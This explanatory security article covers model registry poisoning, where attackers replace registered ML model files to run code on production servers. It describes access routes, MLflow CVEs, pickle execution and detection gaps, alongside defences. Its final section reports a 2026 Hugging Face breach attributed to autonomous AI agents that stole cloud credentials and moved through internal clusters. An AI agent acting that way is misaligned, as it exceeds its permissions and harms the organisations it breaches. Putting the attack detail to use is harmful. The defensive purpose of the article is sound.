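# Model registry poisoning: how a compromised machine learning platform leads to code execution in production

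## What a model registry does and how a model reaches production

A model registry is the catalogue in which an organisation names, versions and approves its trained machine learning models. A trained model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which a training program has adjusted until the model does a task well, such as estimating the chance that a card payment is fraudulent. Organisations retrain such models often, so a single model can have dozens of versions. The registry tracks these versions, and programs that use a model fetch it from there by name.

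In a registry poisoning attack, an intruder changes the files that a registered model name points to, so whoever loads the model afterwards receives the intruder's files. Some model files run code when a program loads them, so this change can let the intruder run code on production servers.

Several widely used products include a registry. MLflow is an open-source platform that companies run themselves or rent from a cloud provider. Amazon SageMaker, Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning (Azure ML) and Google's Vertex AI are machine learning services. Google Cloud's *Custom container requirements for inference* now uses the name Agent Platform for Vertex AI. The products use different terms and default settings, but a model moves through them in much the same way.

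### One model from training to production

Take an invented company that screens card payments with a model called "fraud-score". Version 12 is in production and version 11 is its predecessor.

Version 12 began as a training job. The company has a pipeline, a script that starts when new payment data arrive, trains a model on them and measures how many known frauds the model catches. JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), a security study of six open-source machine learning platforms, describes pipelines of this kind that go on to deploy any model that passes the evaluation. At the end of the job, the pipeline writes out a model package of three files:

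- `MLmodel`, the metadata, which tell other software what kind of model this is and which module should load it;
- `model.pkl`, the model itself, in Python's pickle format;
- `requirements.txt`, a list of the Python packages that the model depends on.

This is a trimmed version of MLflow's layout, which has two more files describing the software environment. The dependency list matters because deployment tools can install whatever it names.

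The next step is registration, which creates a registry record, the entry for one version of the model. In MLflow, the first model registered under a new name becomes version 1, and each later one takes the next number. *Register a Model Version*, in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation, includes a code example of what else a record can contain: the address of a compressed archive in S3, Amazon's file storage service; the address of the software image that will run the model; and a status, "PendingManualApproval".

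The version then needs approval. On SageMaker, someone changes its status to "Approved", usually after checking the model's performance, but a pipeline can also make the change automatically when a score is high enough. According to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*, approval automatically starts deployment in projects built on Amazon's own templates, and changing an approved version to "Rejected" deploys the latest version that is still approved. Editing the status field can therefore replace the model in production.

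The owners of fraud-score use an alias for the same purpose. An alias is a movable label that points to one version of a model. Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases* compares it to a branch name in the version-control system Git. Vertex AI requires one version of every model to have the alias "default", and uses that version when a request gives no version number. At the invented company, the alias is "production". The serving software has always requested "fraud-score, production", so releasing version 12 meant only moving the label from 11 to 12. MLflow recommends using aliases this way, so that reassigning one updates the model that serves production traffic without changing the programs that use it.

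The remaining steps are deployment and loading. A company can build a model into an application or, as in this example, run it as a service that other programs query over the network. Four replicas of fraud-score share the traffic. Each is a serving container, an isolated process environment in which the deployed model answers requests. When a replica starts, it looks up the alias to get the address of version 12's files. It then downloads the three files and passes them to a loader, the library function that builds a usable model from a model package. Each replica does this separately, so restarting the whole service loads the model four times.

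### The record and the files

The replica in this example got an address from the registry and the files from a separate system, the artifact store. MLflow's *Architecture Overview* explains that model files go into cheap bulk storage because they are too large for the metadata database and are read less often than the metadata. Azure ML has the same two layers. Microsoft's *Manage Azure Machine Learning registries* explains that creating a registry also creates storage accounts behind it.

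| | Registry record | Files in the artifact store |
|---|---|---|
| For fraud-score version 12 | Name, version number, alias "production", address of the files | `MLmodel`, `model.pkl`, `requirements.txt` |
| Where it usually sits | A database | File or object storage, such as an S3 bucket |
| Effect of an unauthorised change | The name leads to different files | The same address holds different contents |

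Either kind of change alters what a request for "fraud-score, production" returns. The two layers often have separate permissions, and an organisation may guard one closely but leave the other to a different team.

In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins of X-Force Red, an IBM team that simulates attacks on clients' networks at their request, demonstrates an attack on SageMaker. The attacker has stolen credentials that can read and write S3 but can only read SageMaker, which are the minimum rights the attack needs. The attacker looks up a registered model, replaces its pickle file in S3, and gets a command line on the machine that serves the model once someone deploys it. Because the credentials couldn't edit the registry, the record of the poisoned model stayed unchanged.

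Making records unchangeable does not close this gap. Microsoft's *Work with registered models in Azure Machine Learning* states that users can update only the description and tags of a registered version, and must create a new version to change anything else. That rule keeps the address in the record from changing, but someone can still replace the files at that address. In another scenario, Hawkins uploads altered files to the storage behind a registered Azure ML model.

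The registry and the model files can also belong to different departments. Large companies often train models in one AWS account and keep the registry in another. AWS's *Deploy a Model from the Registry* lists three policies needed to deploy across accounts: one for the group of model versions, one for the repository of container images and one for the S3 bucket. In the set-up AWS describes, the registry account holds the record and has permission to read the files, but the files stay in the training account's bucket. Someone who administers the training account could therefore replace an approved model's files without any rights over the registry.

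MLflow clients can access stored files in two ways. By default, they read and write files through the MLflow server, which holds the storage credentials. This keeps the credentials off people's laptops, but MLflow's *Artifact Stores* warns that everyone with access to the server then shares its access to the files. Alternatively, clients can connect directly to storage with their own credentials, which MLflow's documentation says "might not be a good practice for access and security governance".

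Write access to the registry's records alone can also be enough. Whoever creates a new model version in MLflow supplies the address of its files, and the server checks that address only if an administrator has set a pattern it must match.

Some products narrow the gap. Databricks' older registry, for example, copies each model at registration into a storage location it manages, so a later change to the training job's output does not affect the registered copy. The two layers still exist there, but one system controls both.

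### How registry poisoning differs from corrupting data or weights

Hawkins calls the SageMaker attack "model poisoning", a phrase that people also use for quite different things, and the differences matter for defence.

An attacker who corrupts training data never touches the registry. Suppose someone slips a few thousand mislabelled payments into the training data for fraud-score. The company's own pipeline then trains a bad model, but every later step works as it should. The files in storage are the ones the training job wrote, and the registry record points to them. Checks on the files will not detect the problem, because the data was corrupted before the files were written.

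Altering a model's weights is closer to registry poisoning. The attacker edits the numbers in a finished model so that it gives wrong answers, such as by scoring payments to a certain merchant as safe. An intruder could deliver the altered model by poisoning the registry, but the harm comes from its predictions and doesn't require any code to run when the model loads.

An attack that aims to run code may not make the model's predictions any worse. Hawkins notes that an attacker can add a command to a working model instead of replacing it. A version of fraud-score altered this way could still catch fraud as well as before, and an approval process that measures only accuracy would not detect the change.

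Datasets can occasionally carry code too. JFrog treats this as a separate and much rarer problem. It found only one library, Hugging Face Datasets, that would run a script from a dataset's repository when a user loaded the data.

### Terms for loading and checking files

Inside a running program, fraud-score is an object that combines the weights with the functions that apply them to a payment. To save the model, the training job flattens that object into a file. Deserialization is the reverse step, rebuilding a program object in memory from a stored file. A pickle file can make the loading program call functions while it rebuilds the object. Pickle is the best-known format with this property, but JFrog wrote in 2024 that most model formats then in use supported automatic code execution on loading.

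A digest is a short fingerprint of a file, computed with a cryptographic hash function, that is used to check whether the file is the right one. It changes when the file changes, and unlike an alias or a tag, it can't be moved to other contents. According to AWS's *ModelPackageContainerDefinition*, a SageMaker record can give the address of a container image with either a tag or a digest. Only the digest ties the record to one particular image. However, an intruder can compute a digest too, so if the company keeps the digest of `model.pkl` in the same bucket as the file, whoever replaces the file can also replace the digest.

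An HMAC (hash-based message authentication code) is a fingerprint computed from both the file and a secret key, so an intruder without the key cannot produce a valid one. But checking an HMAC requires the same key as creating one. If the four replicas of fraud-score check an HMAC, each of them holds a key that could also be used to approve a forged file.

With a digital signature, the signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to make new signatures. The replicas would then need only the public key, so an attacker who stole it from one of them could not use it to forge a signature.

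A provenance record is a signed statement of which process produced an artifact and from which inputs. For version 12, it might list the training pipeline, the training code revision and the dataset. The record lets a verifier check whether the expected process produced the file, which is a stricter test than checking whether the file has changed since someone signed it.

### The five steps of the attack

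Registry poisoning that ends in code execution goes through five steps, and a control that reliably breaks any one of them stops the attack.

1. The intruder gains write access to the registry's records or to the artifact store. As the SageMaker scenario shows, one of the two can be enough.
2. The intruder changes what the name delivers. For fraud-score, that could mean a new `model.pkl` at version 12's address, or a "production" alias that points to a version of the intruder's making.
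3. The altered package passes any check that stands between storage and the loader, such as a comparison of digests or the verification of a signature. Where the company has set up no check, this step takes no effort.
4. A program loads the package. It may be one of the four replicas as it starts, or some other job that requests fraud-score by name.
5. The intruder's code runs with the rights of the process that loaded the model, and can read, change or contact whatever that process can.

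## How an intruder gains write access to a registry or its storage

Security researchers have documented six ways to gain the write access needed to poison a registry. Some start with a stolen password and others with a flaw in the registry software. A stolen storage key may give an intruder access only to the files, while control of the registry server usually gives access to the records as well. The flaws described here have CVE numbers, which identify them in a shared catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities.

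### Stolen credentials

All the attacks Hawkins describes depend on valid credentials, which come from ordinary places. He and his colleagues have carried out these attacks in client engagements.

In one scenario, attackers get into a company's network by phishing, reach a data scientist's workstation and find a login for Azure ML. They use it to open a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes code with its output, where the data scientist has typed an MLflow username and password in plain text. Hawkins uses the MLflow login only to copy models, but a login with edit rights could reach both the registry and its storage, because the MLflow server also handles requests for files by default.

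Other scenarios begin with AWS keys that someone left in an organisation's public GitHub or GitLab account. The access a key gives depends on its permissions. The key in the SageMaker poisoning attack could change only the files. A key with full rights over SageMaker lets attackers attach a start-up script to a notebook machine and take control of it. Hawkins notes that such machines often keep credentials for other systems, including MLflow servers, in environment variables.

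An intruder who can edit only the training code may also gain write access to the registry. In another scenario, the attackers find a token for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's code-hosting service, on a shared drive and use it to change a training project. Automation then fetches the new code and runs it on a SageMaker machine, which gives the attackers control of that machine and any credentials on it.

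The Azure ML poisoning scenario starts with device code phishing. The attackers begin a sign-in meant for devices without a keyboard, then persuade a data scientist to enter the resulting code on Microsoft's genuine sign-in page. Microsoft issues the access token to the attackers, who can now do whatever the data scientist can, including, in this scenario, writing to the storage behind registered models.

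No single control prevents this kind of access. Hawkins recommends multi-factor authentication, expiry dates on access tokens, storing passwords in a secret manager instead of in notebooks, and limiting which network addresses can reach the storage. Multi-factor authentication helps least in the cases above, because the victim of device code phishing completes the extra login step for the attackers, and an AWS key usually works without one. An address restriction would help more, since a key copied from GitHub would not work from outside the company's network.

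Hawkins also provides log searches for detecting the attack. The SageMaker search looks for an account that lists models, downloads files and uploads files from the same network address within 24 hours. A job that retrains an existing model might do the same, so a company would probably have to exclude its own pipelines from the search.

### Missing or bypassed authentication

An intruder needs no credentials if the platform does not require authentication. JFrog reviewed six open-source platforms in 2024 and found that many of those with a pipeline feature either had no authentication or left users to add it. Anyone with network access to Seldon Core, MLRun or Metaflow under default settings could run code on the platform. That code can use any registry and storage credentials the platform holds.

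Some developers regard restricting access as the user's responsibility. Ray, a platform for spreading computing jobs across many machines, received a CVE for accepting jobs without authentication. Its maintainers disputed the CVE because their documentation said Ray was not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network. JFrog called that requirement unreasonable and cited research by the security company Oligo, which found that attackers had exploited the weakness on thousands of servers.

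Outsiders can sometimes reach a server on an internal network. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package* lists a flaw in MLflow versions up to 3.4.0 that malicious websites could exploit. If an employee opened such a site, it could make the employee's browser send requests to the company's MLflow server to change or delete experiments, which are MLflow's groups of training runs.

MLflow has an optional login, but in 2026 several flaws let people bypass it. CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* explains one of them. The MLflow server combines two web frameworks, Flask for older functions and FastAPI for newer ones. For the newer functions, a piece of code chose which permission check to apply to each request. When it did not recognise a request's address, it returned no check, and the server let the request through. Anyone on the network could therefore list, submit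 and cancel jobs without a password, even though administrators saw a login prompt and could reasonably think the server was protected.

CVE-2026-0545 covers the same job functions, but it could let an intruder go beyond submitting jobs and change a model. According to GitLab, an outsider may be able to run code on the server if an administrator has enabled job execution and allowed at least one job function. That code could then use the server's storage and database credentials to change files and records. CrowdSec describes exposed servers as "trivially taken", but this seems too strong for servers where job execution is off.

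Default passwords are a more direct way in. MLflow's login feature comes with a configuration file containing a standard administrator password (CVE-2026-2635). If nobody changes the password, an intruder can log in as administrator and edit the records. CVE-2026-33866 is less serious because it gives only read access, letting logged-in users download model files they have no permission to see. However, Hawkins's poisoning attacks also begin by downloading the model.

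Upgrading MLflow fixes CVE-2026-2652, but many administrators had little reason to hurry before the CVE appeared on 15 May 2026. The maintainers had corrected the code on 18 February and released version 3.10.0 two days later. CrowdSec saw the first attack on 20 July and then counted 352 attempts from 129 network addresses over 17 days. It recommends version 3.11.0, the first version that the GitHub advisory lists as safe. It also advises putting MLflow behind a virtual private network (VPN) or a proxy with its own login check. Such a proxy would have blocked the requests that MLflow wrongly accepted.

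### Server flaws that expose cloud credentials

An MLflow server on a cloud machine can get its storage credentials from the provider's metadata service, an internal address that gives temporary credentials to programs on that machine. Outsiders cannot contact this address directly, but CVE-2026-64849, a server-side request forgery flaw, allowed them to make the server request the credentials and pass them on.

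The flaw was in MLflow's webhooks, which are messages that the registry sends to a chosen web address when, for example, someone registers a new version. A test function sends a trial message and shows the user the reply. MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the CVE record, describes two mistakes. MLflow checked the original address but followed redirects without checking the new destination. It also looked up the address again before sending, so the name could pass the check and then lead to a different machine. Either mistake could let the message reach the metadata service, and the test function would then show the reply to the intruder.

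GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in MLflow. Versions before 3.9.0 did not check webhook addresses at all, though an attacker had to log in first. Version 3.10.0 added protection against forged requests, but Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, published by SecurityWeek, reports that attackers could bypass it.

Accounts differ on who was at risk. MITRE lists all versions before 3.15.0 as affected and describes the test function as open to anyone. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, says the flaw begins with version 3.3.0 and that an intruder can exploit it without a password only if the server's authentication is off. The authentication condition may exclude few servers in practice, because MLflow's default server leaves the webhook functions open without a login.

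The MLflow flaw became public on 2 August and received a CVE number on 17 August, according to Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026). The security company watchTowr said that attackers began exploiting it within hours of the number being assigned. On 19 August, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) also noted. CISA urged federal agencies to install the fix, MLflow 3.15.0, within two weeks.

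None of these reports shows anyone replacing a model. watchTowr's evidence comes from honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attackers. The company told Cyber Daily that attackers were trying to extract credentials from MLflow servers in the cloud, but in the statement that Arghire quotes, it said that attackers were stealing them. Neither article names a victim or links stolen credentials to a later attack. In Cyber Daily's article, an engineer at the security company ArmorCode says that in the worst case the intruder could reach storage and other systems.

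CrowdSec classified 79% of the attempts against servers exposed by CVE-2026-2652 as infrastructure takeover, 17% as preparation for ransomware and 5% as data theft. The sample is small and the categories are CrowdSec's own, but the results suggest that these attackers were not especially interested in models. An intruder who takes over an MLflow server for another purpose may still have write access to every model on it.

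With CVE-2026-64849, write access depends on what the stolen credentials allow. The flaw's severity score is 9.3 out of 10, with a high rating for exposing data and a low one for changing it, but these ratings cover only the flaw's direct effects. If the credentials allow writing to the artifact store, the intruder can replace model files. Changing registry records requires another secret, such as the database password, or credentials that also give control of the database.

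Upgrading closes the flaw but does not cancel credentials an attacker has already copied. watchTowr therefore advises companies to review their logs and check whether credentials may have leaked. Version 3.15.0 is also no longer enough. Pentest-Tools, which sells vulnerability scanners, lists two later flaws in MLflow's support for third-party scorers, tools that grade a model's output. CVE-2026-115886 is another request forgery flaw that requires no login, and CVE-2026-116692 allows code execution. Both date from October 2026 and affect versions before 3.17.0.

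### Flaws in file-path handling

CVE-2025-11201 and CVE-2026-2033 let an intruder run code on an MLflow server without logging in, because the server did not properly check file paths supplied by users. According to GitLab, one flaw is in model creation and the other is in the handling of stored files. Code on the server can use the server's credentials to change both records and files. Upgrading is therefore the main control, and running the server under an account with few permissions limits the damage.

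### Predictable storage names

Google Cloud requires every storage bucket to have a name that is unique across all customers. If software builds bucket names from information that outsiders can guess, such as a project name and a region, an outsider can create a bucket with the expected name before the company does. If the software doesn't check who owns the bucket, it may store the company's models there and later load whatever the outsider has put in their place.

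CVE-2026-2473 was a flaw of this kind in Vertex AI Experiments, the part of Google's service that tracks training runs. Such a flaw gives the intruder control of files but not of registry records. The company's storage permissions offer no protection, because the bucket belongs to someone else. To prevent this, the software has to use bucket names that outsiders cannot predict or check who owns the bucket. Customers can also avoid automatic names by creating a bucket themselves and specifying it in their training code.

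### A malicious public model

An intruder can also get in through a model that a data scientist downloads. JFrog describes an attacker who uploads an attractive model to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. When a data scientist downloads and loads it, which takes about three lines of code, the attacker's code runs on their machine. JFrog had already seen malicious models on Hugging Face that targeted data scientists.

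From there, the attacker looks for a way into the company's registry. JFrog lists three: a registry without authentication, a software vulnerability, and credentials stored on the machine. Stored credentials are likely to work, because data scientists need registry access for their jobs. They give the attacker the same rights as the data scientist, which may cover both records and files, and the attacker can then infect other models in the registry.

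The most direct control is to open public models in an isolated environment with no company credentials and no access to the registry. Malicious code in a model may still run there, but it has no credentials to steal. JFrog also recommends allowing only model formats that do not run code when loaded.

### Permissions that limit all six routes

A software update fixes a particular flaw. Permissions limit what an intruder can change after getting in, so they also help against flaws that nobody has found yet.

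The company that runs fraud-score should first turn on MLflow's login before anyone uses the server, replace the default password, and place a VPN or authenticating proxy in front. People without an account could then no longer reach the functions affected by CVE-2026-2652 and CVE-2026-64849. An intruder with a valid password could still get in, so the company also needs to limit what each account can do.

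The four replicas of fraud-score only need to read models. If their credentials cannot write to the registry or the artifact store, an intruder who takes over one replica cannot use its credentials to poison the model for the others. The MLflow server is harder to restrict because it needs write access by default. The company could keep approved models in a separate bucket that the server can read but not change. An intruder who stole the server's credentials could then change models still in development, but not the files of version 12.

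The company should also separate the rights to train, register and approve models. For fraud-score, the permissions could look like this:

| Identity | Registry records | Model files |
|---|---|---|
| Training job | No write access | Can add files to a training bucket |
| Registration service | Can create new versions | Can copy files from the training bucket to the approved bucket |
| Approver | Can move the "production" alias | Read only |
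| Serving replica | Read only | Can read the approved bucket only |

With this arrangement, someone who steals the training job's credentials can create a malicious file but cannot put it into production alone. Someone who steals the approver's password can switch fraud-score to another registered version but cannot supply new files. The last row means that if an intruder points a record to the training bucket, the replicas will not have permission to load the file. The registration service needs the strongest protection because it can write to the approved bucket. It should do nothing except register models, and no employee should use its credentials for daily work.

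Automation can undo the separation between the rights to train, register and approve models. If one pipeline does all three with a single set of credentials, anyone who can change its code effectively has all three rights. The company can keep the process automatic by giving each stage its own identity. The approval stage must still check where a model came from as well as its accuracy.

The company should enforce these limits in its cloud account as well as in MLflow, whose permission checks have failed before. GitLab lists a flaw in MLflow versions before 2.10.1 that let users with edit rights delete files they should not have been able to delete. Another flaw, in versions through 3.10.1, let a user upload an `MLmodel` file with a hidden script that ran when someone else viewed the file in the web interface. If that person was the approver, the script could act with the approver's rights.

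Storage permissions also do not protect the copy that a replica downloads. MLflow versions before 3.11.0 set overly loose permissions on temporary folders for model files, especially on drives shared by several machines. An intruder with access to such a folder could alter the model between download and loading, without changing the registry or the bucket.

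## Four ways to change what a registered model name delivers

An intruder with write access can change what "fraud-score" delivers by overwriting the model's files, registering a malicious new version, moving the alias, or interfering with the download. These methods require different permissions and leave different traces in the registry, though overwriting the files leaves none.

### Overwriting the files of version 12

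The intruder uploads a new `model.pkl` to the address that holds the original. The record for version 12 keeps its number, address and alias, so nobody looking at the registry would notice. The next replica to start follows the alias to version 12 and downloads the intruder's file.

To do this, the intruder must know the address and have permission to write there. The address can be easy to find. Snyk's *mlflow@2.22.5*, the security company's list of known flaws in that MLflow release, includes one that let logged-in users look up the names and file addresses of models they had no permission to see. MLflow fixed the flaw in version 3.10.0.

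More accounts may be able to write to a model's files than a company expects. Slides from a 2025 talk by Hawkins show that a registered version on SageMaker or Azure ML points to a training job, whose output is the model's files. Unless the company copies those files elsewhere at registration, anyone with credentials to write training output may still be able to overwrite the model after its approval. One team may also be able to write to another team's storage. SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI* describes an execution role (the set of rights under which SageMaker runs notebooks and jobs) that could read and write buckets belonging to other domains, SageMaker's separate working environments.

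A flaw in MLflow had a similar effect. MLflow can receive a large file in several parts, but it did not check whether the user had rights to the specific files in these uploads. According to *CVE-2026-2651*, an entry from Croatia's national computer security team, CERT.hr, an attacker with a low-privilege account could therefore overwrite other users' model files if the MLflow server handled files on behalf of its users. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. The entry names 3.10.0 as the fixed version but also lists a development build of 3.10.1 as vulnerable, so a later release is safer.

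### Registering a malicious version 13

The intruder can also leave version 12 alone and register a version 13 with malicious files. The four replicas would not load it, because the "production" alias still points to version 12. But if the company also has a nightly job that rescores the day's payments and always requests the latest version of fraud-score, that job would load version 13 the same night.

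The intruder needs permission to create versions and a place to put the files where the nightly job can read them. Restricting the addresses a record may contain would help, but MLflow's address checks have failed before. GitLab lists a flaw in MLflow versions up to 3.9.0 that let an outsider skip the check and read files from the server by labelling the new entry as a prompt (a stored text for a language model) instead of a model. Reading files is a different harm from poisoning a model, but the flaw is a reason not to rely on the address check alone.

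Approval can stop version 13 if every program loads only approved versions and the reviewer checks where the files came from as well as the test scores. The simplest way to protect the nightly job is to have it request the "production" alias, as the replicas do.

An older MLflow flaw allowed a variation on this attack. In version 2.11.1, according to GitLab, an attacker could use specially encoded characters to create a second model with the same name as an existing one. Someone who asked for the original might then get the attacker's model.

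### Moving the alias

Moving the "production" alias to another version affects all four replicas the next time they load the model. This requires only the right to change aliases, but it delivers the intruder's code only if a registered version already contains that code. An intruder could register version 13 and then move the alias to it, or overwrite the files of version 7, which nobody has used for a year, and move the alias there. Overwriting version 7 avoids touching the files of version 12, which the company may watch more closely.

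The registry shows the label's new position, but the company releases every new model by moving this label, so the change looks like an ordinary release. Whether anyone has to approve the move depends on the company's process. If reviewers approve versions but any data scientist can move the label, an intruder with a data scientist's password can release an old version that already passed review.

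A company can allow only one release service to move the "production" alias and have that service refuse any version without a current approval. On Vertex AI, the "default" alias needs the same protection.

### Changing the address or the downloaded copy

The remaining way is to replace the file address in version 12's record, so that the loader fetches different files. Azure ML does not let users do this, but such restrictions cover only changes made through the product. Someone with the password to a self-hosted registry's database could edit the record directly. The version would still appear as number 12, with its old approval, and only a comparison with an earlier copy of the record would reveal the change.

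The intruder can also wait until a replica has downloaded the right files, then swap them before the replica loads them. MLflow's flaw in temporary folders made this possible. NVD's *CVE-2026-4137*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one function that created folders every user of the machine could write to and another that created folders everyone in the same user group could write to.

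The flaw matters most where several machines share a network drive, which is the default on Databricks, according to NVD. Snyk considers it exploitable only in such an environment. If the fraud-score replicas shared such a drive, an intruder on one machine could alter files that another was about to load. OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the severity 7.0 out of 10 (*CVE-2026-4137*, 2026). The attacker needs local access and few rights, but the attack is difficult, probably because the swap must happen between download and loading.

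MLflow 3.11.0 fixes the flaw, which existed because an earlier fix for the same kind of problem was incomplete. The folder permissions on the serving machines are therefore worth checking after upgrading.

### What an approver would see

The following table compares the changes, assuming that a person reviews each new version in the registry before release.

| Change to fraud-score | Permission needed | Visible change in the registry | Would the approval step see it? |
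|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite version 12's files | Write access to the artifact store | None | No, approval came earlier |
| Register a malicious version 13 | Right to create versions, plus storage that the loading program can read | A new version | Yes, but programs that take the latest version may load it first |
| Move "production" to another version | Right to change aliases | The label points to a different version | Only if moving the label needs approval |
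| Change the address in version 12's record | Right to edit the record, or access to the registry's database | A different address under the same version number | Only if edits trigger a new review |
| Swap the files after download | Write access to the temporary folder on the serving machine | None | No |

### IBM's demonstrations on SageMaker and Azure ML

The best public evidence that overwriting files works comes from the two demonstrations by Hawkins at IBM. Both replace a registered model's pickle file, and they differ mainly in the access the attacker starts with.

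On SageMaker, the attacker starts with stolen AWS keys. Hawkins says the attack needs at least two of Amazon's ready-made policies, one giving full access to S3 and the other read-only access to SageMaker. The S3 policy seems broader than the attack requires, because it allows every operation on every bucket in the account. Judging by the log entries he associates with the attack, the attacker only looks up models, checks whether the bucket keeps old versions, downloads a file and uploads another. Keys that can read and write a single model bucket would probably be enough, and many training jobs have that much access.

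On Azure ML, the attacker starts with an access token phished from a data scientist. The attacker lists the workspaces and models the data scientist can see, then replaces the files in the datastore, Azure ML's connection to the underlying storage. Hawkins does not state the minimum permissions the attack needs. The data scientist's account could evidently read the model and write to its storage, but other accounts in the same company might have fewer rights.

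After the model is deployed, the Azure ML attack gives the attacker a command line on the machine that serves it, as the SageMaker attack does. Hawkins includes a screenshot of this result only for Azure ML.

In the set-up he used, neither service stopped him from replacing a registered model's files, but the demonstrations don't show how often the attack would succeed elsewhere. He calls the altered file a simple proof of concept, and in describing the client engagements he doesn't name the clients or say which checks they had in place. Neither scenario includes a digest comparison or a signature check before loading. However, IBM's team has published a tool that automates the upload, so an intruder with the right credentials would not need much knowledge of machine learning.

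### Why approving the record does not protect the files

Because the SageMaker attack needs no right to change the registry, stricter approval rules there would not stop it.

Suppose the owners of fraud-score required two managers to approve every version, and both approved version 12 after looking at its test results. When the intruder replaces `model.pkl` a month later, the version's status is still "Approved", although neither manager has seen the new file. Requiring a third approval would not prevent this. Someone could also replace the files during the review, after the tests but before the approval.

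Approval protects the files only if it applies to their exact contents. The company could record a digest or signature at approval and have every replica check it. It could also run the tests on the copy in the approved bucket, which training jobs and data scientists cannot change. Each replica would then load the files the reviewers tested, as long as nobody can overwrite them.

### Preventing overwrites in storage

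Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file for a set period after it is stored. Object versioning keeps the old contents when someone uploads a new file to the same address. Companies often turn on both, but on Amazon S3 the combination may not stop the attack.

S3's write-once feature, Object Lock, protects each stored version of a file separately. It prevents an intruder from destroying the original `model.pkl`, but S3 will still accept a newer version at the same address. A production replica that fetches the file by address alone gets the newest version, which is now the intruder's. The original remains available for recovery.

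To close this gap, the replicas can request a particular stored copy by its identifier instead of taking the newest, or the company can add a rule to the bucket that makes an upload fail if the address already holds a file. The second option is easier to apply to existing software because the replicas can keep requesting files the same way.

The refusal rule works only if every model version has its own location. Some pipelines write each new model to the same location, so they routinely overwrite the old one. The owners of fraud-score could instead give each version its own folder, ideally with the digest of the files in the folder's name. No legitimate job would then have a reason to write to version 12's folder again, and the company could raise an alarm on any attempt.

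These protections depend on who can change the storage settings. AmazonS3FullAccess, the S3 policy in the IBM scenario, also allows someone to remove rules from a bucket, delete old copies of files, and override Object Lock in its weaker "governance" mode. In "compliance" mode, nobody can shorten the lock period, including the account's owner. The company should therefore let only a few administrators change bucket settings, using accounts that they don't use to train or deploy models.

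Write-once storage does not stop a malicious version 13 at a new address, a moved alias, an edited record or a swap on the serving machine. Preventing the first three requires limits on who can change the registry, and preventing the swap requires private temporary folders for the replicas.

### Detecting the change in logs

In January 2025, there were few public rules for detecting attacks on machine learning platforms, as Hawkins and Thompson noted in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*. Hawkins has since published detection searches for both of his poisoning attacks.

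Besides the listing, download and upload already described, the SageMaker search requires the same identity to read a model's details and check the bucket's versioning setting, all within 24 hours. The Azure ML search also combines reads of models and datastores with downloads and uploads in storage, but it matches them by subscription and resource group (a set of related Azure services). Its results show which account replaced which files and which model the files belong to. For MLflow, Hawkins provides searches for model listings, model downloads and log entries that contain the name of IBM's attack tool, MLOKit. None is specific to poisoning, so a company that runs MLflow would have to write its own search.

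All these searches depend on the right logs. CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service, records downloads and uploads of individual S3 files only if the customer turns that on. Without those entries, the SageMaker search would find nothing even during an attack. AWS also recommends logging all regions, because a log set up for one region contains only that region's events.

Even with complete logs, the SageMaker search would miss several versions of the attack:

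- An intruder might use one stolen account to find the model and another to upload the file, or spread the work over more than a day.
- Someone who already knows the address, such as a former employee, has no need to list models first.
- If an intruder uploads the file through a flaw in the MLflow server, the storage log shows the server's own identity, which uploads files all day.
- Registering a version, moving an alias or editing a record may not involve the sequence of downloads and uploads that the search looks for.
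- A swap in a temporary folder happens on the serving machine and leaves no entry in the storage log.

An intruder may also be able to alter the logs. SentinelOne found that the SageMaker role it examined could reach the bucket holding CloudTrail logs if the customer had misconfigured it. Customers can prevent this by keeping logs in a separate account where nobody who works on models has write access.

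The company could catch more with a few simpler alerts based on how it releases fraud-score. Only the registration service should upload to the approved bucket, so an upload by any other identity should trigger an immediate review. So should a version that did not come from the training pipeline, or any move of "production" without a planned release. These alerts do not require one identity to perform a whole sequence of actions. They would still miss an intruder who controlled the registration service, and they report a change only after it happens, so a replica that restarts in the meantime may already have loaded the file.

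### Restoring a clean version

The company should first pause deployments and prevent automatic restarts where possible, to stop further loading of the malicious files. It should then revoke the stolen credentials, since an intruder who still has them can repeat the change. It should also keep a copy of the files for the investigation.

The repair depends on what the intruder changed. If the intruder moved the "production" alias, the company checks that version 12's files are intact and then points the alias back to that version. If the intruder added a malicious version 13, the company withdraws it and finds every program that loaded it. On SageMaker, rejecting an approved version can automatically deploy an older one, so withdrawing a version needs some care.

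Overwritten files are harder to deal with. If object versioning was on, the original `model.pkl` is still in storage, but the most recent old copy may not be clean, because the intruder may have replaced the file more than once. The company should check any old copy against a digest stored where the intruder could not write. Without one, it can look for a copy from before the intruder first got in, or retrain the model from data and code that it trusts. It should then register the recovered model as a new version at a new address, so that programs and caches do not use the altered one in its place.

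This is easier if the company has kept its older models. Hawkins advises deleting unneeded model files, which leaves intruders less to steal. But version 11 may be the only working replacement for version 12, so the company should keep at least one earlier version that it has tested.

Replacing the files does not undo what the intruder's code has already done. The company has to use a clean image to rebuild each machine that loaded the altered model, and replace the credentials that were on it.

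### Evidence of use by real attackers

A short search of public reports found no confirmed case of attackers poisoning an organisation's own model registry. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because overwriting a file leaves no mark in the registry and many companies probably don't keep the storage logs that would reveal it. A company that discovered such an attack might also not disclose it.

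The closest known intrusion took place at Hugging Face in July 2026. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) describes how an attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processes datasets, then collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI later concluded that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

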